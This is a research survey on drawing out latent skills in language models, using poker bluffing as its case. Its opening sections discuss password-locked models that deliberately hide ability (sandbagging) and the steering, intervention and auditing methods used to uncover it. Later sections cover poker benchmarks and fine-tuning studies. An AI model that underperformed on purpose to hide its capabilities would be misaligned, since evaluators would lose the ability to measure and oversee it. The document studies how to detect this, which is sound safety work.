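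Le and colleagues dispute the finding that steering fails. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Their method instead sets the activity along that direction to the level it has when the model is answering properly. In the locked models they examined, performance stayed low until the level passed a threshold and then jumped, so steering that fell short of it had almost no effect. Their method recovered nearly all of the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, and it worked on some coding models. It failed on models with circuit-breaking. A failed attempt to elicit a skill may therefore mean only that the tester applied a suitable method at the wrong strength.

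In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) also recovered much of the performance that newer open models had suppressed on instruction. They did this by switching off a small share of the models' internal components. In all these experiments, however, researchers had caused the suppression themselves. Le and colleagues also found that prompts and fine-tuning that hid a skill left different traces inside the model, and that a correction for one did not work on the other. If honesty training makes a model reluctant to bluff, that reluctance may take yet another form, and methods developed on password locks might not remove it.

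### Measuring how little training is enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, restricts training much as the soft-prompt test does, by freezing nearly all of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The researchers picked a few parameters at random, trained only those, and compared the result with the same model after they had trained every parameter. The measure is

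share of the gap recovered = (score after limited training − original score) / (score after full training − original score).

If a model scores 20% originally, 80% after full training and 50% after limited training, the limited training has recovered half the gap. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Between these points, recovery followed an S-shaped curve. The pattern held across tasks, model families and model sizes.

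Nobody had planted the skills in this study, so the argument that the models already had them depends on how small the change was. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a common size, a hundred of them hold at most 200 bytes, or about two or three lines of text, which is too little for a course in mathematics. Ten thousand parameters hold 20 kilobytes. A list of betting rates for the 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em, at one byte per hand, takes up 1.3 kilobytes and covers a single decision. About fifteen such lists would fit, and the full game has vastly more decisions than that. If a change of that size produced sound bluffing throughout hold'em, the model must already have had most of what it needed.

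Part of such a gap may come from formatting, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends scoring only the answer itself. The paper also proposes a measure of how much useful information a model takes from its training data:

excess description length = the sum, over all training examples, of (loss on the example before training on it − final loss on new examples).

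Loss here is measured in bits, and it falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. A probability of 50% is a loss of 1 bit, and 87% is a loss of 0.2 bits. Suppose that two models both improve from 1 bit to 0.2, and for each model we add up how far its loss is above 0.2 on every example. If the first model gets there after a single example, the sum is 0.8 bits. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, the sum is about 400 bits, which means it took in about 500 times as much information to reach the same final loss.

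A single example can be enough when the model already knows several possible rules and the example fits only one of them. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure to real models, found that drawing out a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. It included controlled tests that varied whether a model already had relevant knowledge, which is the comparison that matters most for bluffing.

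A few examples don't draw out a skill in every model, though. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from a stronger model restored a good deal of reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. They apparently learned to imitate the solutions without learning to reason better. A small model might likewise learn the language of poker strategy from demonstrations and still bet badly.

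### From planted skills to bluffing

If a few demonstrations were enough to make a model bluff well in a wide range of positions, these experiments would support the view that it already had the skill, but they wouldn't show that it had been holding back. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging (2025)*, auditors had to work out which models were hiding ability. Training on a single example exposed a password-locked model, which then scored higher than it had with the password. But the same method also raised the score of a model that was hiding nothing by 10 percentage points on one group of tasks. Ordinary models can improve quickly too, because a plain test misses some of their ability.

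Slow recovery is much harder to interpret. A password-locked model has been fully trained in the hidden skill and has practised switching it on at a signal. A general language model may never have been trained to bluff. It may have read about bluffing and learned to calculate odds from mathematics problems without ever combining the two while playing against an opponent. If it then needed thousands of hands to improve, it might already have had a weak form of the skill that was hard to reach, or it might have learned the skill from those hands. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They expect a model to need more examples when it produces good answers less readily, and they consider their results less informative about accidental failures to draw out a skill than about deliberate hiding.

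A better comparison would use a model with a hidden bluffing skill, which none of the experiments described here did. Researchers could train a model until its exploitability in a medium-sized poker game was low, then lock that ability behind a password by training the model to imitate a player who never bluffs when the password is missing. They could then give the same unlocking training to the locked model and to an ordinary model that also never bluffs. If the locked model recovered after 20 demonstrations and the ordinary one needed 20,000, the ordinary model probably lacked much of the skill. If both improved equally fast, the ordinary model probably had most of the skill already. Researchers could also repeat this with several locked models that had different amounts of practice before locking, to measure how quickly a partly learned skill returns.

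### Demonstrating a frequency

Such an experiment would need good demonstrations, which are harder to make for bluffing than for mathematics. One correct solution to an equation is a good demonstration, but one bet with a jack doesn't show that the same player should check the jack two times out of three. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on their small sets of demonstrations many times over, and a model trained this way on a single bet would learn to bet every jack. Even if 12 separate demonstrations were randomly sampled at the right rate, the set would contain exactly four bets less than a quarter of the time.

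A learner needs many single hands to estimate a rate accurately. If a player bets a third of their jacks, each jack provides on average only 0.025 bits of evidence that the rate is a third rather than a quarter. To favour a third by odds of 20 to 1, a learner needs about 4.3 bits, or roughly 170 jacks. A model that needs 170 demonstrations of one decision may therefore learn no more slowly than the mathematics models that needed only one, because each hand contains much less information.

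The selection step in expert iteration fails here. Suppose that a model already bets a third of its jacks, which is the equilibrium rate, and plays 640 hands as second player with a jack after a check. It bets about 213 times. In half of those hands the opponent has a king and calls. In the other half the opponent has a queen and calls a third of the time, so about 71 bets win a chip. Every other hand loses. The 64 best hands are therefore all successful bluffs, and a model trained to imitate them would bluff with every jack after a single round. Averaging the results for each action would prevent this but, like other outcome-only rewards, would not teach the model the right rate.

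It is better to demonstrate the probabilities themselves, such as "bet 33%, check 67%", which poker solvers can supply. Greenblatt and colleagues did something similar on the exam questions. They trained a locked model on another model's probabilities for the possible answers, and it recovered about as well as it did with the correct answers alone. When testing a poker model trained this way, the tester has to sample its moves, because scoring only the most likely answer, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, would hide any mixed strategy.

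If every demonstration in Kuhn poker uses a bet equal to the ante, the model can memorise a bluffing rate of "one in three". Adding demonstrations with a bet of half the ante means that no single rate fits them all. The tester can then try a third, unseen bet size. If the model finds the right rate there after two or three demonstrations, it could probably already do some of the necessary reasoning.

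Even these demonstrations cover only equilibrium play. To demonstrate opponent prediction, the examples must also include the record of earlier hands and pair the same jack with different records that call for different bets. If the record never changes the right bet, a model can copy every demonstration perfectly without using the record.

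## How general models play poker without special training

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the usual poker test for language models, is much larger than Kuhn poker, which has only six possible deals. The hold'em game tree has more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions. Each player gets two private cards, then five shared cards appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. In any round, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. The results below come from general models that researchers only prompted, without training them on poker. Some of these models may have practised poker during their developers' training, but outsiders can't check this.

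### A near-perfect opponent

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial poker program. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. The program's developers trained it on hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it computes an approximate equilibrium as it plays. In 2022, it beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion program, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands, while a strong professional typically wins about 5.

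Each language model played 5,000 hands and started every hand with 200 big blinds. The harness described the cards, the chips, the legal actions and the betting so far in that hand. The model replied with an action, an amount and a sentence or two of reasoning. It had no calculator and no record of earlier hands.

Even 5,000 hands are too few if one simply counts chips. Suppose that the result of a hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds, which roughly fits the benchmark's data. The average over 5,000 hands then has a standard error of 15/√5,000, or 0.21 big blinds a hand, which is 21 per hundred hands. To distinguish a professional's edge of 5 from zero with 95% confidence, a tester would need

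(1.96 × 15 / 0.05)² ≈ 346,000 hands.

GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost about $1,900 for 5,000 hands, so a match of that length would cost about $130,000.

Provost and colleagues cut the number of hands by a factor of about ten with AIVAT, a method for removing luck from the score. It makes three adjustments:

- It replaces the hand that GTO Wizard AI held with an average over all the hands it could have held, given how it bet.
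- Whenever someone deals cards, it compares the estimated value of the new position with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference.
- It does the same for GTO Wizard AI's own choices, whose probabilities are known.

The differences in the second and third steps average to zero over all possible cards and choices, so subtracting them favours neither player. This holds even if the estimates are poor, although poor estimates leave more luck in the score. AIVAT can't correct for luck in the language model's choices, because nobody knows how likely the model was to make each one.

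GPT-5.4 shows how much this matters. It finished its match 29 big blinds per hundred hands ahead. Averaging over its opponent's possible hands reduced that to 5.52, of which 9.59 came from lucky cards and 13.77 from lucky choices by the opponent:

5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84.

Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips, by 21 per hundred hands, but its adjusted score was a loss of 20. Both models would have appeared to beat a superhuman program if only chips were counted.

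### The scores

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested two newer models against the same opponent in April and May 2026. The table combines its results with those Provost and colleagues published in March. All figures are adjusted for luck and are in big blinds per hundred hands.

| Player | Result | Standard error | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 | 2.5 | April–May 2026 |
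| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum thinking | −17.0 | 2.8 | April–May 2026 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | March 2026 |
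| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | March 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | March 2026 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | March 2026 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | March 2026 |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 | 1.7 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | March 2026 |
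| *Always checks or calls* | −241.0 | 13.4 | March 2026 |
| *Acts at random* | −284.9 | 15.1 | March 2026 |
| *Always bets everything* | −380.6 | 2.2 | March 2026 |

Three of the language models did worse than a player who folds every hand, and two more did about as badly. The best lost roughly as much as Slumbot did in 2022, or a little less. Li and colleagues caution that this comparison is indirect, since the models never played Slumbot. The differences among the top five are too small to rank them confidently.

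GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* still said in June 2026 that no language model had won. None of these scores covers the models of autumn 2026, and earlier models had been improving quickly. GPT-4 lost more than eight times as much as GPT-5.3, which came out less than three years later. Reasoning before each move accounts for part of the improvement. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 big blinds without it and 17.8 with it, so reasoning cut the loss by more than two thirds without any new training.

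### What kind of mistakes the models make

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A player can choose an action that a perfect player would never choose, which loses chips even against an equilibrium opponent. A player can also choose a reasonable action too often or too rarely, as the "nit" does in Kuhn poker, which loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark measures only the first kind. A loss of 13 big blinds therefore doesn't show whether a model bluffs too little.

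In the records of play, GPT-5.3 responded to an opening raise by raising again only with its best hands and calling with almost all the others it played, so an observant opponent could fold all but strong hands to those raises. Provost and colleagues found that the models mixed their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI did and rarely considered the full range of hands that either player might hold. They think the models are probably highly exploitable, though they didn't measure this.

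The prompt may partly explain the lack of mixing. It gave each model the sole goal of maximising its expected winnings against a program approximating an equilibrium. Against a perfect equilibrium, every action in a correct mix earns the same on average, so a model that always picks the same one is following its instructions. A fairer test would use a prompt stating that the opponent is studying the model's habits.

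Some mistakes come from misreading the cards rather than from bluffing. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, mostly by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Claude Opus 4.5 once mistook an eight on the table for a king, then considered a bluff based on a nonexistent pair of kings. GPT-4 misread three fives among the shared cards as five of a kind. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain only some of the models' losses.

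### Expert rules in the prompt

Li and colleagues tried to repair these faults without training. Their system, PokerSkill, uses an ordinary program to read the cards, classify the situation and add only the relevant advice to the prompt. The program also limits the model to a few reasonable actions. Experienced players wrote the advice, which covers about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. It includes tables of how often to play each starting hand. With PokerSkill, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands, Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.0 to 8.7.

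Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models already have the strategic knowledge but need help applying it at the right moment, which this report would call an unused skill. Their claim resembles the knowing-doing gap that Lin and others found in smaller poker games. But a prompt with this much expert advice supplies much of the skill itself, so it fails the standard that Greenblatt and colleagues set for drawing out a skill. When Li and colleagues ran the rules without a language model, always taking the first action the rules allowed, the loss was 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5's loss without the rules.

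GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than the rules alone by 7.5 big blinds, about 2.6 standard errors, so the model probably contributed something. The two Claude models' advantage could be due to chance. Always taking the first permitted action is a crude way to use the rules, and a slightly better program might have matched GPT-5.5. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from strategy and how much from having a program read the cards correctly.

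### Language models against each other

In most other poker tests, language models play one another. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025, updated 23 December), 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. Each game lasted 100 hands. Models kept their chips between hands and were out if they lost them all. A rating system called TrueSkill turned the finishing orders into scores around a baseline of 1,000. GPT-5.2 came first with 1,131.8, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1,090.3. No single style dominated. GPT-5.2 played many hands with steady aggression, while Gemini 3 Flash came third with cautious play. Llama 4 Maverick, which entered many pots but seldom bet, did badly.

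Vals AI calls the results of single games extremely noisy. One model finished first in one seating and went out early in another. To reduce the noise, Vals AI replayed the same shuffles with the players in different seats. It also compared how models played one hand in which they held a pair of aces, the best starting hand in the game. The results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. The model that won the most had miscounted its chips. It began the hand with 209, put in 120 before the first shared cards were dealt, and wrote that it had 149 left.

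A language model can also beat other models because they play terribly. Ohanian (2026), in *LLM Poker Arena*, ran 1,000-hand matches between six models in January 2026, and GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per hundred hands. With ordinary blinds, a player who folds every hand alternates between losing half a big blind and a whole one, which adds up to 75 big blinds per hundred hands. On average, GPT-5.2's opponents lost nearly twice as much as they would have by folding every hand. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won a five-day event among nine models from 2025 by playing the most consistently. According to the article, most of the field had trouble with bluffing and basic mathematics.

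Such results are weak evidence about exploitability because they depend on the opponents' faults. If the models all fold too often, the one that bluffs most recklessly could finish first.

In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced a poker contest on Game Arena, a platform run by Google's Kaggle where AI models compete in games. The announcement came on 2 February 2026. The top eight models would play two-player no-limit hold'em, and the final leaderboard was due two days later. Kelly writes that models must infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their styles. A ranking by wins can't show which models did this, because a model that ignores its opponents could also win by making fewer blunders.

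Softmax, which runs a poker contest for AI programs, reports exploitability separately. The programs play full hold'em, as well as Kuhn poker and Leduc (a game with six cards and two betting rounds), where exploitability can be calculated exactly. Softmax deals every shuffle twice with the seats rotated, so both sides get the same cards. This removes much of the luck and, unlike AIVAT, doesn't require knowing a player's strategy.

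### Thinking time in small games

In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, the blogger weyxie tested whether models could work out good play for themselves. The tests used simplified games based on the last betting round of hold'em, when all the shared cards are on the table and neither hand can change. weyxie measured how much each model's strategy lost to equilibrium play, how much it lost to an opponent who made the best possible reply, and how well the model could exploit a fixed strategy. The second measure is close to exploitability, which the larger benchmarks leave out.

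A quick 2026 post describes one person's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. All three did poorly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet and Opus played close to equilibrium and did well on all three measures, even as the games became more complicated, while Haiku still did poorly. More thinking time led to better play. The post gives no scores, exact game rules or number of trials, so readers can't check how close to equilibrium the models played.

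If the result holds up, the two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, must have bluffed at roughly the right rate, because a player who never bluffs is usually easy to exploit in games of this type. Thinking time doesn't change a model's parameters, so both models could already work out when to bluff, and a fixed limit on their grasp of the concept is unlikely. The result is also evidence against a strong reluctance to bluff with chips, though not against a reluctance to lie in words.

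The advantage that reasoning gave Sonnet in small games didn't appear in Sattiraju's test on 11,000 positions from full hold'em. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the solver's action 59% of the time, while Sonnet 4.6 with a limited reasoning budget chose it 49% of the time. The budget may have been too small. The scoring is also doubtful, because it accepts only one type of action per position even where good play requires a mixture.

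The size of full hold'em is one likely reason models play it poorly. A model can work through every branch of a toy game in its written reasoning, but in hold'em it has to rely on remembered advice and rough estimates. weyxie blames the weak play on a lack of poker expertise and on confusing training data, which would make it a training-data gap. Misreading cards is a separate problem that better reasoning about bluffs wouldn't fix.

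Models' ability to adapt to a particular opponent remains almost untested. GTO Wizard AI never changes its strategy, and its harness hides earlier hands from the models. Vals AI lets models see earlier hands but publishes no measure of whether they use them. weyxie expects larger models and more thinking time to overcome every weakness except, perhaps, modelling opponents. The third measure in weyxie's test comes closest to testing this skill, but it's unclear from the post whether the models had to work out the fixed strategy from play or read it in the prompt. If they read it, they only had to calculate a reply. Hiding the record of earlier hands, as Murgoci and colleagues did with their poker network, would test prediction more directly.

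## Training language models to play poker

Researchers can easily generate examples of good poker play with a solver, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium. The solver can label as many positions as computing time allows, and a language model can learn to copy those labels through supervised fine-tuning. If models play badly because they have had too little practice, this training should help a great deal.

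### Copying a solver

In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models to play six-player no-limit hold'em. They trained the models on 110,000 positions, 30,000 from before the first shared cards and 80,000 from after them, and tested them on 11,000 others. The test has equal shares of folds, calls, checks and bets, because a model could score nearly 90% on an ordinary sample of hands by always folding.

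| Model | Same action as the solver | Same action and same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no poker training | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4, no poker training | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | 62.7% | 51.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 78.3% |

After training, Llama-3-8B doubled its agreement with the solver and overtook GPT-4, a far stronger model at most other tasks. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. The smaller Llama-2 models could not follow the poker instructions before training, so Llama-2-7B must have learned to give answers that were both readable and good.

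Higher scores also went with better results in play. Zhuang and colleagues saved three versions of Llama-3-8B from different points in its training and had them play 50,000 two-player hands against one another. The final version beat the earliest, which agreed with the solver 61% of the time, by 51 big blinds per hundred hands. It beat the middle version, which agreed 70% of the time, by 25. If the results of single hands vary about as much as in GTO Wizard's benchmark, the standard error over 50,000 hands is about 7 big blinds per hundred, so luck is unlikely to explain either margin.

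### A loss to GPT-4

The same fine-tuned model then lost to GPT-4 by 22 big blinds per hundred hands, despite its higher test score. The match was limited to 1,000 hands because of cost, which leaves a standard error of about 47 big blinds per hundred hands, so the result doesn't show which player was better. The records of their play are more informative.

Training taught the model to bluff before the flop (the first three shared cards). It raised again with strong hands such as a pair of kings, and also with weaker ones such as a king and a ten of different suits. GPT-4 raised again only with the very best hands, so an opponent who noticed could safely fold. GPT-4 also gave up its blinds (forced bets) too often and lost chips at this stage.

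After the flop, the fine-tuned model was too passive. It bet or raised 0.3 times per betting round on the flop and the next card, compared with 0.8 times for GPT-4, and it folded more than a solver would. It did especially badly against "donk" bets. When the shared cards appear, a player usually checks to the opponent who made the last raise before the flop. A donk bet is a bet made instead of that check. GPT-4 made one in 15 of the 60 hands where it had the chance, and won all 15. A player who normally won two-thirds of such hands would win 15 in a row only about once in 440 tries.

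Solvers seldom make donk bets, which are bets into the player who raised last, because that player usually has the stronger range of hands. Zhuang and colleagues built their training data assuming that both players play like a solver, so it contained few of these bets. They say a donk bet loses in the long run if the opponent answers it properly. Copying a good player's decisions had not taught the model how to exploit a bad player's mistakes.

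Zhuang and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain how a player closer to equilibrium can still lose. Suppose one player always chooses rock, and another chooses rock half the time and scissors half the time. The second player's exploitability is half a point per game, since an opponent who always plays rock wins half the games and ties the rest. The first player's exploitability is a full point, since an opponent who always plays paper wins every game. Yet when the two play each other, the second player loses half the games and ties the rest. Similarly, a model can become less exploitable during training and still lose to a particular opponent whose faults happen to exploit its own.

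### Learning from a professional

Maugin and Cazenave (2025), in *SpinGPT*, first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 320,000 decisions by Maugin, who had played three-player online tournaments professionally. The resulting model chose the same action and exact amount as Maugin in 80% of positions that were not in its training data. A perfect score was impossible because Maugin varied his actions in the same position and adapted his play to his opponents. The model received only the current hand as input, so it could not detect those adaptations.

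They then trained the model on 270,000 positions from a solver, along with 50,000 of the human examples to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. They call this stage reinforcement learning, but the model played no hands. Instead, the training raised the probability of the solver's best action relative to worse ones. The final model chose the same type of action as the solver 78% of the time, counting bets only if they were within half a big blind of the solver's. It also beat the version that had only copied Maugin by 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands, with a margin of error of 7.2.

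The version without solver training also played Slumbot, the former champion program, and at first lost heavily. Its tournament hands had started with 25 big blinds per player, and betting everything is often right with so few. Against Slumbot each player had 200, and the model kept betting everything. Maugin and Cazenave added a rule that replaced these bets with ordinary ones, and the model then won 13.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 30,000 hands.

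The margin of error on that win is 12.9, so the true figure could be between 0.5 and 26.3. That range includes both a practical tie with Slumbot and a bigger win than GTO Wizard AI's, which Provost and colleagues put at 19.4. The solver-trained version never played Slumbot. Even a clear win would show only that the model had exploited faults in Slumbot, as GPT-4 did with the model from PokerBench.

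In both projects, the model played well in positions like those it had practised and badly in others. Gaps in the training data would produce this pattern, and more varied examples might fix both faults. The pattern also suggests that the models learned many separate responses more than a general method for finding a good one.

### What the training data leave out

A model can also fail to learn because its training data has the wrong content, no matter how much data there is. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes a pilot study that fine-tuned an open Qwen model on posts from Two Plus Two, a long-running poker forum. The model became fluent in poker terms such as "bluff" and "pot odds", but it didn't reliably make decisions close to a solver's. This helps explain why general models, whose pretraining probably included a good deal of similar text, can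 discuss bluffing well and still play badly.

Solver labels can also penalize a model for mixing its actions as the solver does, which directly affects bluffing. PokerBench includes only positions where the solver takes one action more than half the time, and counts that action as correct. If the solver bets 55% of the time and checks 45%, a model that always bets scores 100%, while a model that mixes as the solver does averages 55%.

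This rule would teach a Kuhn poker player never to bluff. The second player bets only a third of jacks and calls with only a third of queens, so the rule would count checking every jack and folding every queen as correct. A model with a perfect score would play the second position exactly like the "nit". A first player who knew this could win an average of a sixth of a chip per hand, instead of losing an eighteenth.

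The labels in SpinGPT have a similar problem. Maugin and Cazenave trained it on the action the solver valued most highly. When the solver mixes equally good actions, tiny errors in its calculations can decide which one becomes the label. Training on the solver's probabilities avoids this, and *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* uses them as its main training target.

Neither project tested opponent prediction. Each position came without a record of earlier hands, so the model could not distinguish between opponents with opposite habits. Maugin and Cazenave suggest labelling the data by the opponent's skill, or letting the model infer an opponent's tendencies from past hands, but leave this to later work.

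### Three faults in models' reasoning

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about training. Sattiraju credits their study with finding a "knowing-doing gap". They first had models with no special poker training play Leduc and limit hold'em, a version of hold'em with fixed bet sizes, against four conventional programs. One of these, CFR+, computes an approximate equilibrium. In limit hold'em, DeepCFR, a version that uses a neural network, replaced it. The other three, NFSP, DQN and DMC, are neural networks that learned by trial and error.

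In each 100-hand match, the players played 50 shuffles twice, swapping seats the second time. The table shows chips won or lost per match.

| Model | Leduc, against CFR+ | Leduc, average of four opponents | Limit hold'em, against DeepCFR | Limit hold'em, average of four opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −114 | −135.5 | −323.5 | −205.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −68.5 | −73.0 | −101 | −121.6 |
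| Qwen2.5-72B | −25 | −9.1 | −57.5 | −44.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −24 | +14.0 | −205 | −46.7 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | +9.0 | −167 | −71.2 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −2.6 | −117 | −42.2 |

Every model lost to the equilibrium programs, though some of the larger ones beat the trial-and-error networks in Leduc. In the paper's text, GPT-4o won 41.5 chips from NFSP and 60.5 from DQN, but in its table those figures are for GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4o won 34 and 53.

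If a typical Leduc hand wins or loses about three chips, luck alone gives the total for a match of only a hundred hands a standard deviation of about 30 chips. Playing each shuffle from both sides reduces this somewhat. The small models' losses are too large to be bad luck, but the order of the last four models in Leduc is weak evidence of which plays better.

Dai and colleagues found three recurring faults in the models' written reasoning. The models used rules of thumb where they should have calculated. They made factual errors, such as when GPT-4o rated a king and a ten as a weak hand, although it wins about 60% of the time. They also sometimes concluded that they should take one action and then took another, a mismatch called the knowing-doing gap.

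The paper's example of this gap is doubtful. According to the text, Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold a bad hand and then raised. In the printed transcript, however, the model mislabels a two of clubs and a ten of hearts as a "suited connector" (two neighbouring cards of one suit), concludes that raising is best, and raises. GPT-4o's hand with the king and ten, which the paper uses to illustrate the other two faults, is a better example because the model concluded that it should call and then folded.

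To measure the faults, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models, from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). In Leduc, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.95 for using principles rather than rules of thumb, 0.86 for factual accuracy and 1.68 for acting on its reasoning. No model scored below 1.53 for acting on its reasoning. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because GPT-4.1-mini also graded itself and a language model wrote the "professional" reasoning used as a standard. But if they are roughly right, the models mostly did what they had decided to do, and the problem was how they decided. That is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that models have unused skill, in which a model already knows the right move but fails to make it.

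### Regret as a reward

Dai and colleagues then tried to correct these faults in Qwen2.5-7B through training. They used CFR+ to choose actions for about 5,000 positions and GPT-5-mini to explain each one in the style of a professional. After fine-tuning the model on these examples, they used reinforcement fine-tuning, scoring every action. This avoids penalising a sound bluff just because the opponent called.

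The scores were based on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by taking an action than they earned on average with their current strategy. For example, the second player in Kuhn poker might hold a jack after a check and bet it a third of the time. If the opponent folds every queen, betting is worth −0.5 chips on average and checking is worth −1, so the current strategy is worth about −0.83. The regret is then +0.33 for betting and −0.17 for checking. If the opponent calls with every queen, betting is worth −2 and the current strategy is worth −1.33, so the regret is −0.67 for betting and +0.33 for checking.

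Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind CFR+, uses these numbers to find an equilibrium. A program plays both sides of a game repeatedly. After each round it adds every action's regret to a running total, and in the next round it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If the program folds queens too often, the regret for betting a jack grows and it bluffs more. Folding a queen then loses more money, so the program calls more, which makes bluffing less profitable. The two sides keep adjusting to each other, and the average of their strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

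Dai and colleagues took regrets from a solver that had already finished this process and turned them into a reward:

reward = (regret of the chosen action − average regret of the legal actions) / standard deviation of those regrets.

This gives the model immediate feedback on whether a bet was better or worse than the alternatives, whatever cards the opponent turned out to hold. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Every decision in Kuhn poker has two legal actions, so the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by two chips or by a hundredth of a chip.

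The reward can't teach a model to bet a jack one time in three. Since the solver's regrets no longer change, the same action, either the bet or the check, always gets the +1, and a model that maximised its reward would always choose it. Only the penalty for moving away from its starting point would limit this. In counterfactual regret minimisation, the mix of bets and checks comes from two strategies that keep adjusting to each other, and this training removed that adjustment. The model practised against an opponent that acted at random, which also gave it no pattern of play to predict.

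### How much the training helped

Dai and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B by having them play against the four conventional programs and four language models without poker training. The figures are again in chips per 100 hands.

| Training | Kuhn, against CFR+ | Kuhn, average | Leduc, against CFR+ | Leduc, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −36 | −28.8 | −68.5 | −47.9 |
| Regret rewards only | −5 | +4.1 | −55 | −23.6 |
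| 5,000 examples, then outcome-only rewards | −14 | +10.7 | −103.5 | −72.6 |
| 5,000 examples, then regret rewards | −2 | +17.1 | −34 | −9.8 |

The full method halved the loss to CFR+ in Leduc and nearly eliminated it in Kuhn poker, where the model lost two chips. But a player who never bluffs in Kuhn poker also breaks even against an equilibrium strategy, so this result doesn't show that the model learned to bluff at the right rate. Dai and colleagues don't report the model's betting rates or its exploitability, though both are easy to calculate in such a small game.

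They also write that regret rewards without the 5,000 examples brought no improvement in Leduc, citing a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini. But their table lists that loss under the model trained with outcome-only rewards. The model trained with regret rewards alone won 2.5 chips from GPT-4.1-mini and improved on average, so the examples helped but were not necessary for improvement.

Training with outcome-only rewards, in which the model played against copies of itself, made it worse at Leduc than before. Dai and colleagues describe two forms of the reward, one based on chips won and one that gives 1 for winning a hand and 0 for anything else. The second form ignores the stakes and gives the model no reason to fold, because a fold and a losing call both score 0. Whichever form produced the result, failure with such a crude reward is weak evidence about what the model could learn from a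 better one.

Like the model trained on forum posts, this model learned to sound like a poker player before it learned to play well. Training changed its explanations more than its understanding of the cards. In Leduc, its score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, higher than o4-mini's 1.80, but its factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. In one hand, the trained model said calling was the solver's choice when calling was not a legal move.

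### ToolPoker and Cicero

Dai and colleagues concluded that the model could not calculate well enough by itself, so they built ToolPoker, a system in which Qwen2.5-7B sends each position to a solver. The solver returns an action, the chance of winning and the hands each player is likely to hold. The researchers added solver calls to their 5,000 examples and fine-tuned the model on them. They then used reinforcement fine-tuning on 400,000 positions. The model received a reward of +1 for matching the solver's action and −1 for not matching it, with bonuses for correct formatting and successful calls.

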